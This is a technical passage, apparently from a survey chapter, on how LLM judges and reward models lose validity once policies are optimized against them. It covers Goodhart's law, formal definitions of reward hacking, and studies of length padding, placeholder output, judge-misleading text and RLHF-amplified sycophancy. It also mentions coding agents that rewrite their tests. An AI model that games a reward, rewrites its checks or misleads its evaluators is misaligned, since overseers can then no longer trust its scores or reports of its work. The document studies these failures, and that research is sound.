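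| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

The model trained on correct labels answered poorly on the chats, but it still represented who had written them about as well as before. It seems to have applied the cues of news writing, which mislead in chats. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels.

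The experiment shows that labels can set the direction of a readout, but not that they caused the decline in the released models. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in the official version of OLMo 2. Larger models may do better. In a pilot with four commercial models, none classified more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages clearly better than chance.

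### Giving a model the weights

Prompts can also change how a model weights cues. In Laubrock's study, including sixteen labeled examples in the prompt reliably improved results on the chats in 8 of 11 conditions, though post-trained models remained less accurate than their base versions wherever the study compared them. In Weller and Barkett's study of fair-trial cases, a second prompt instead described the desired weights in words, calling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator depending on its weight in the European Court of Human Rights' past decisions.

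This helped the models whose weights had least resembled the court's. The cosine similarity between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's rose from −0.21 to 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from −0.06 to 0.63. Models that had started above 0.8 barely changed. Across all models and prompts, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.85. Showing a model how its weights had deviated and asking it to correct itself was less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 even more but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity by 0.35.

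The same approach largely failed on a set of German consumer credit records, which Weller and Barkett treat as a bank's past decisions. The five models they tested started with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the models were right 44 to 54 percent of the time, while a regression on the same 20 cues reached 71.5 percent. The cues predicted the models' own decisions well, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94, so in lens terms the models had high consistency but matching close to zero. Describing the bank's weights raised the similarities by at most 0.24 and left them all at or below 0.21.

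Part of the remaining mismatch may be desirable. The bank's decisions gave foreign-worker status a relative weight of 0.13 and personal status and sex 0.16, about as much as length of employment. When the prompt described these weights, the models relied more on the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan, as the bank had. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and did not rise in the fifth. How closely a model matches such a policy is a separate question from whether it should. The models' own descriptions of their weighting would not have revealed the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 percent of cases, but its fitted weight on that cue fell from 0.15 to 0.03 once the prompt described the bank's policy.

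## How optimization makes a valid cue invalid

A judge that tracks quality well on an audit distribution may stop doing so once a policy trains against it, even though the judge stays the same. Training changes the population of responses, and the judge's validity depends on that population. For an idealized policy, we can calculate exactly when more optimization pressure stops improving quality.

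### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt, and write θ for 1/β, so that a larger θ means more pressure. The optimal policy given earlier is then:

π_θ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(θ·r(y)) / Z(θ)

Let Q(y) be the true quality of response y. Its average under π_θ is:

E_θ[Q] = E_ref[Q · exp(θr)] / E_ref[exp(θr)]

Differentiating with respect to θ by the quotient rule gives:

dE_θ[Q]/dθ = E_θ[Q·r] − E_θ[Q] · E_θ[r] = Cov_θ(Q, r)

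The right side is the covariance of quality and score among the responses that the policy writes at that level of pressure. A little more pressure therefore improves quality only while higher-scoring responses still tend to be better. The covariance under the reference policy determines the effect of added pressure only at the very start of training.

This result comes from a derivation for an ideal policy, not from training runs. It assumes that the policy reaches the optimum at every θ, that score and quality are fixed functions of the prompt and response, and that the averages are finite, which bounded scores and quality guarantee. With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Differences between prompts do not affect it because the policy has no control over which prompts it receives. A judge's scores may correlate well with quality simply because answers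 to easy questions are better and score higher, but if the judge cannot rank two answers to the same question, training against it does not improve quality.

In lens terms, the covariance is achievement within the prompt multiplied by the standard deviations of quality and score. The identity also holds if Q is replaced with any cue. For example, average length grows at the rate Cov_θ(L, r), so it can grow even if the judge's score depends not on length but on something that tends to accompany it.

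*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same derivative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the total change instead of the rate:

E_θ[Q] − E_ref[Q] = Cov_ref(Q, exp(θr)) / Z(θ)

For agreement with a user's false belief, the formula predicts that weak optimization pressure increases sycophancy if responses that agree score higher on average than responses that correct the user. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. The formula uses only the reference policy's responses, so one could in principle forecast the outcome before training. At high pressure, however, the forecast depends almost entirely on responses that the reference policy almost never writes, so no realistic sample would contain them.

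### A judge that rewards length

Suppose a judge scores only length, so r = L, and length has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Quality is Q = 0.3L − 0.05L², which peaks at L = 3. Reweighting the length distribution by exp(θL) shifts its mean to θ and leaves its variance at 1. Mean quality is then 0.3θ − 0.05(θ² + 1), and the covariance of quality and score is 0.3 − 0.1θ.

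| θ | Mean length | Mean quality | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.82 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.97 |

On the reference policy's responses, this judge's scores correlate almost perfectly with quality. At θ = 3 they no longer correlate with quality, and at θ = 6 the correlation has reversed and mean quality has returned to its starting value. An audit of the reference policy's responses would probably miss the turning point at L = 3, since only about one in 740 is longer than that.

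In this example, the KL divergence from the reference policy is θ²/2, which is 4.5 at the peak and 18 at θ = 6. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, in general, the divergence grows with θ at a rate of θ times the variance of the scores. Best-of-n sampling would need about 450 samples per prompt to reach a mean length of 3, and more than half a billion to reach 6. Best-of-n could therefore reach the point where the judge's score is no longer a valid cue, but undoing the whole gain would take impractically many samples.

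### When only the averages move

The decline comes from the squared term. If the cues, quality and score are jointly normal, exponential reweighting shifts each variable's mean by θ times that variable's covariance with the score and leaves every variance and correlation unchanged.

The two-cue judge from the worked example, which weights evidence and length equally, had an achievement of 0.40. At θ = 3, its average score has risen by 3 standard deviations, evidence and length by 1.5 each, and quality by 1.2. With weights in the right proportions, quality would have risen by about 1.34. The excess weight on length therefore slows the improvement but never reverses it, and the validities measured before training stay correct throughout.

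Quality can keep rising without normality. Reweighting multiplies the probabilities of two equally scored responses by the same factor, so their relative probability never changes, a property that *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls level-set invariance. Mean quality at each score is therefore the same under π_θ as under π_ref, and pressure changes only how often each score occurs. If mean quality rises with score everywhere, the covariance cannot be negative. Overall average quality can fall only if mean quality decreases as score increases over some range of scores.

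Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, go further and state that average true quality changes direction at most once as pressure grows. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". Their theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it needs a further condition. It holds if the curve of mean quality against score changes direction at most once. Without that, it can fail even when their stated conditions are met. For example, if scores r are normally distributed and the true reward is 1 + sin(r), the average at pressure θ is 1 + 0.61·sin(θ), which rises and falls indefinitely as θ grows.

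Three responses are enough to show the typical rise and fall in quality under optimization pressure. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write an unusable answer (score 0, quality 0), a concise correct one (score 2, quality 3) and a padded one (score 3, quality 1). Average quality is 1.33. At θ = 0.5 it rises to 1.54, because the pressure has mainly reduced the share of unusable answers, which have both the lowest score and the lowest quality. Once those are nearly gone, the average score can rise further only if padded answers replace concise correct ones. At θ = 2 average quality is down to 1.24, and it approaches 1 as θ grows.

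*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the same pattern geometrically. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and optimization moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it hits a face and has to turn. Each turn can take it in a direction that lowers the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The environments were small simulations with randomly drawn rewards, so the percentage is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that a decline is not inevitable.

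### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither version explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal form, selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal form, someone intervenes on the measure or its causes and breaks its link to the goal. In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. The forms often occur together, and they do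 not exactly match the ways a cue can lose validity.

### Selection on error

Many responses with very high scores owe part of their score to error. When a score equals quality plus independent normal noise, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality.

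This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional form, which they consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an example from models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too high.

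Selection on error can weaken a correlation without lowering quality. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.40, best-of-16 sampling raises mean quality by 0.7 standard deviations. Yet among the selected responses the correlation is only about 0.23, because their scores vary less. (Unlike exponential reweighting, best-of-n narrows a normal distribution as well as shifting it.)

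*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form describes only the unavoidable loss from using an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong. The covariance identity supports this distinction, since normal, independent error cannot lower quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. But discounting changes which responses the policy picks only when some scores are less reliable than others, because applying the same discount to every response leaves their ranking unchanged.

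### What heavy-tailed error adds

The reassuring result for normally distributed error depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may offer no protection when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

The proof constructs a policy that writes a response scoring above some threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average score by roughly c, which can be arbitrarily large. As t grows, these high-scoring responses become vanishingly rare, so the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks toward zero, and the penalty shrinks with it. If quality is light-tailed, average quality ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

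The covariance identity does not apply when r has a heavy upper tail, because the average of exp(θr) is then infinite for every positive θ and the optimal policy in the formula does not exist. Many policies score highly, and the details of the algorithm determine which one training would find.

Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that measure and goal correlate negatively among the top scores when the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's. The two results are consistent, because if mean quality first rises with the score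 and later returns to the average, it must fall in between.

When text length is limited, a reward model's scores have a maximum, so they cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though they could behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 2 points above the average, and the language model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. These results show no sign of heavy tails, though tests on a few small reward models cannot rule them out in others.

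Light tails do not guarantee improvement, because the error may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exactly right for very good and very bad responses but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but as the threshold rises, middling responses get almost all of the highest scores. (They give the limit of mean quality as 0, but it works out to 1 standard deviation above average, so mean quality still levels off.) They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why quality falls in practice even though the reward models they tested look light-tailed.

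### Cues that trade off

Selection can also create a relationship between two previously independent cues. Suppose the reference policy writes four kinds of answers equally often: long with evidence, long without evidence, short with evidence, and short without evidence. A pass-or-fail judge accepts any answer that has evidence or is long. An answer's quality is 0.6 if it has evidence, plus 0.2 if it is long.

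Strong pressure eliminates the short answers without evidence and leaves the other three kinds equally common. All the remaining short answers have evidence, but only half of the long ones do. The correlation between length and quality therefore falls from 0.32 to −0.19. Lengthening any answer would still raise its quality by 0.2, and average quality rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

Two independent cues stay independent if the score simply adds them and the policy is the exact exponential reweighting. They become correlated when scores have a ceiling or when selection keeps only a narrow range of scores. Manheim and Garrabrant have no separate category for this effect, but their model of Campbell's law, a case of the adversarial form, uses it. In that model, an agent chooses its own measure so that the regulator's later selection will create a correlation between that measure and the agent's goal.

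### A cue in every response

A cue that every response has cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. For a yes-or-no cue that appears in a share p of responses, the correlation with quality is:

corr(X, Q) = d · sqrt(p(1 − p)) / sd(Q)

Here d is the difference in mean quality between responses with and without the cue. In the earlier WebGPT-style example, a reward advantage of 0.23 for long answers raised their share from 50 to 99.7 percent at β = 0.04. If d and the spread of quality stayed the same, the correlation between length and quality would drop to about a ninth of its original value.

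The cue may still affect the quality of each response. If readers need headings to follow an answer, removing them makes the answer worse, however common headings are. But regression on the trained policy's responses would estimate this effect poorly, because too few responses lack headings. Counterfactual pairs would avoid this problem because they compare the same response with and without headings.

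Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar effect under the causal form of Goodhart's law. In their example, two tests correlate because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains every student in that skill, the remaining differences come from other factors and the scores correlate less, even if grades rise.

Shapira and colleagues show that the product p(1 − p) also limits how far optimization can shift a trait. If the reference policy nearly always corrects a false belief, there are few agreeing responses for optimization to amplify. This limit is weaker under strong optimization pressure, because a rare trait can still become dominant if responses with that trait score high enough.

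### Extreme values

The length-only judge illustrates the extremal form. Under the reference policy, a straight line accounts for 95 percent of the variance in quality and the squared term for 5 percent. Learning the squared term does little to improve a reward model's fit to those responses, but that term determines the outcome once the policy moves far enough. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "model insufficiency" for cases like this, where a simplified relationship is accurate enough in the observed region but fails outside it.

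They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which even a perfectly learned relationship stops applying past some boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A length limit on answers might be a similar case, since extra detail improves an answer up to the limit, but another paragraph beyond it cuts off the conclusion.

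*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses length to illustrate the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and argues that this form probably accounts for most of the decline in quality in its experiments. The argument is partly by elimination, since independent normal noise would not cause a decline. The paper does not identify which cues stopped tracking quality.

### Cues without the work

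Many cues are valid because producing them normally takes work. A long answer is often long because the writer had more to say, and a citation usually means that someone consulted a source. A language model can produce length and citations without that work. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and that surface features are easier to produce than better reasoning.

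In the earlier example of 100 thorough and sketchy answers, 70 percent of the long answers and 40 percent of the short ones were good, although length itself had no effect on quality. Suppose a policy now pads the 40 short, sketchy answers. Of the 90 long answers, 47 are good, or 52 percent. The 10 remaining short answers are all thorough, and 8 of them are good, or 80 percent. Length now predicts a worse answer instead of a better one, even though no answer's quality has changed.

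This is the causal form, and Manheim and Garrabrant call setting the measure directly "metric manipulation". Average quality falls only if the cue displaces something valuable. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) writes the reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature, α·q + (1 − α)·s. If s is independent of q under the reference policy, the formula implies that the feature only weakens the pressure on quality. If s is more common in bad responses, optimization can lower quality, and Gans gives an example where this happens even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

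Exact exponential reweighting preserves the mix of responses at every score, so it could not pad answers selectively in this way unless padding changed their scores. Real training changes the policy through many small updates, and the policy may learn to pad before it learns to reason better. Quality can then fall even at a fixed score. This can be tested by comparing the reference and trained policies' responses to the same prompts at equal scores. If the trained policy's responses are worse, training has done more than move the policy along the old curve.

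Whether a policy that learns to pad counts as an example of the adversarial form depends on whether one regards it as an agent with goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this form the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the cobra effect, an agent with an incentive to raise a measure finds a way to do so that the regulator had not considered. Reinforcement learning fits that description fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

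### Defining reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_1(π) and J_2(π) be a policy's average reward under two reward functions, such as the true one and a proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

This standard is very strict. Suppose three responses have qualities of 0, 2 and 3 and scores of 0, 1 and 3, so the judge ranks them perfectly. A policy that always writes the middle response has an average quality of 2 and an average score of 1. A policy that writes the worst response half the time and the best response the other half averages 1.5 on both. The second policy has a higher average score but a lower average quality, so quality and score form a hackable pair. Exponential reweighting would still never lower average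 quality with this judge, because quality rises with the score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every mixture of actions is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. In their example, a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward even if optimizing the proxy would be very unlikely to find them, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

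Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy here. The proxy must first have a positive correlation with the true reward under that policy. This excludes cases such as optimizing the negative of the true reward, which was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

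J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

They describe hacking as the breakdown of a correlation, but their formal test is whether true reward falls. The difference matters because a correlation can weaken while quality improves, as best-of-16 sampling showed. In one of their simulations, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the two correlate under ordinary driving. Cars trained on this proxy block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Training without regularization led to hacking, as they define it, in all five environments they tested, one of which used a language model.

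The correlation requirement has a weakness when applied to a language model, because it pools responses to different prompts. A judge could meet it by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, even if it gave the worse of two answers to the same question the higher score. Training would then lower average quality from the first step, without any change in how score relates to quality within a prompt.

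Khalaf and colleagues instead set the threshold at the point where true reward starts to fall while proxy reward keeps rising. The three definitions give different results for the length-only judge.

| Definition | What counts as hacking | For the length-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Score and quality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders | Hackable before training starts |
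| Khalaf and colleagues | More pressure lowers quality while the score rises | Hacking above θ = 3 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Quality is below the reference policy's, though score and quality correlated under that policy | Hacking above θ = 6 |

Between θ = 3 and θ = 6, the policy is still better than the one it started from, but it would have been better with less training. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding whether to use the trained policy at all, and Khalaf and colleagues' for deciding when to stop training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and uses its threshold to prove that a corrected reward is safe.

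### Was the judge wrong all along?

One could object that no cue became invalid in these examples. The judge gives each text the same score before and after training. If the quality of a text is also fixed, the judge would have misscored the same texts before training, and optimization only made those texts more common.

This objection is correct about individual texts, but ecological validity is a correlation in a population. For the length-only judge, correlations of 0.97 and −0.97 are both accurate, each for a different set of responses. The objection is strongest for a cue that never affected quality, such as length in the example of thorough and sketchy answers. Rewarding length itself was already a mistake, but it was hard to see because length correlated with thoroughness. An auditor could have found it before training by padding a short answer and seeing the score rise though the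 answer was no better.

For the length-only judge, the effect of the cue differs between the two populations. Slightly lengthening an average answer from the reference policy improves it by 0.3 per unit of length, while slightly lengthening an answer of length 6 makes it worse by 0.3 per unit. Counterfactual pairs from the original audit distribution would correctly show that length helps, so they would not reveal the problem. The auditor would need pairs made from the trained policy's responses, or at least from much longer responses.

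Even the quality of a given text can change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Training can similarly change the value of a language model's expressions of doubt. "I am not certain of this date" helps readers as long as the policy writes it only when the date is doubtful. If training makes the policy add the sentence to every answer, readers can no longer use the same sentence in the same answer to decide which dates to check. The covariance identity does not cover this case because it assumes that quality is a fixed function of the text, and the objection fails because it makes the same assumption. Training may make a judge's previously correct score for that answer wrong.

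## What has been observed when models train against a judge

The covariance identity describes an ideal policy. To study real training, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the training judge, such as an answer key, a stronger judge or a careful human reader. To show directly that a cue lost validity, they would have to correlate the cue with that measure separately on the reference policy's responses and the trained policy's. None of the main training studies does this for a named cue. A few measure achievement, meaning whether the judge's verdicts still track quality. Most infer a loss of validity from a rise in the judge's score while quality fell or stayed level.

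### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues got their 2 percent figure for WebGPT by grouping answers by length into 20-token bins and averaging the gain in score within each bin. They repeated this on two other datasets, Stack and RLCD, each with its own reward model. Stack consists of technical questions whose labels come from upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply when prompted for helpful text and another when prompted for unhelpful text.

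| Dataset | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Gain in score | Gain at similar length | Share of gain | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 58% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 63% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 58% |

All three runs used reinforcement learning with β = 0.04. The starting model's answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so there was little to gain from making them longer. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the within-bin figures are based on a small overlap in length. Runs with a stronger KL penalty, which had more overlap, gave shares of 15 percent for WebGPT and 57 percent for Stack. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward often stopped the score from rising at all.

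The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, a panel of twelve prompted OpenAI models used in place of human evaluators. The panel preferred the trained policy on every dataset, so quality may have improved, but Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may favor longer responses. They did not measure whether length still predicted quality after training.

In a later experiment, *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded length. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers, using a formula instead of a learned judge to score responses. The formula added up citations, legal jargon and word count. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a weak KL penalty. Over 476 training steps, the average response grew from 107 words to 193, and accuracy on 320 separate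 test questions fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7 percent.

Almost all of that drop came from missing answers. The model was prompted to put its answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit. Responses grew until the limit cut off the last line, and the share with a readable answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. When the trained model answered, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent before training. But the 66 percent is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the trained model got one of five right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

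Sahoo and Shenk also measured the correlation between score and correctness during training, which few studies do. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. The formula therefore never tracked correctness, so training did not make a valid score invalid. The correlation is hard to interpret late in training because a missing answer counts as 0, halfway between right and wrong, and correctness varies little once most answers are missing.

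*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose score and accuracy moved together at first. Its reward included separate points for searching, for citations that looked grounded and for following the format. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent a later collapse, which suggests that the length limit was not the main cause, though it was for the legal model.

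### Proxy and gold scores

Human labels cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so many studies measure quality with a second, stronger judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the standard design in 2022. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimization pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

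Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, they are:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b·log d)

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

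Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was no wider for the larger policy. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this result depends on the training settings.

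The study did not isolate any cue. Its gold judge was also a reward model, so the curves show the proxy's scores diverging from another judge's scores. Any loss of true quality has to be inferred from that divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 and, separately, reweighted the same samples exponentially, but did not train a policy.

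Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K and M comparisons, it gives an upper limit on the gain in quality:

gain ≤ σ · sqrt(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, however far the model moves from the reference policy. More data helps slowly, because a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent.

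The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variance in peak gold score, and a linear fit in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain at that size. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse. These fits don't show how far quality falls past the peak.

The most recent evidence of the fall in gold scores comes from LLM judges that grade with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini checked each response against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the response to meet. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, used the same kind of list to grade responses to questions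 from other benchmarks, and its grades served as the gold score.

On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The decline was larger on the science questions, and it occurred in all three model sizes.

| Model size | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
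|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The training judge rarely rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted, but the share of criteria that it accepted and the gold judge rejected averaged 40 percent late in the 8-billion-parameter model's medical run. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift a whole curve up or down, so it could not make the curves diverge. The curves could still diverge if the gold judge's errors changed as the policy changed.

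Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science questions every response ran to the length limit. This suggests that structure and length were among the cues involved. By then, structure had probably stopped indicating a well-organized answer, but the study did not measure how structure correlated with the gold score at any stage.

### Judges that reason before scoring

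*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge would solve the problem. It compared judges that give a score directly with judges that first write out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues made both kinds by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 0-to-9 scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Most of the reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and without a KL penalty, and had the gold judge score the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

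The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge before any policy trained against that judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The test used 738 examples from a public preference dataset, so the scores measure agreement on an audit distribution.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
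| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without that teaching | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without that teaching | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, taught brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

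A judge's agreement with the gold judge on the audit distribution was a poor guide to the outcome of training against it. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policies trained against it still lost gold score. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline in gold score and allowed a higher peak, but neither larger size nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

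Most policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them. By then, a policy's judge gave almost every response the same score, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies with high gold scores had learned to write text that misled both the gold judge and the judge of a separate benchmark, so those scores are not evidence of high quality. In any study that uses a gold judge, if its score falls while the proxy's rises, at least one of the two judges has stopped tracking quality. If both scores keep rising, quality may be improving, or the judges may share a weakness, which is a particular risk when one has learned from the other's reasoning.

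### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is easier to test because researchers can choose questions on which agreeing with the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false belief, either as a suggested answer or as a challenge to a correct one ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses endorsing the false belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The rate was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher for the challenges.

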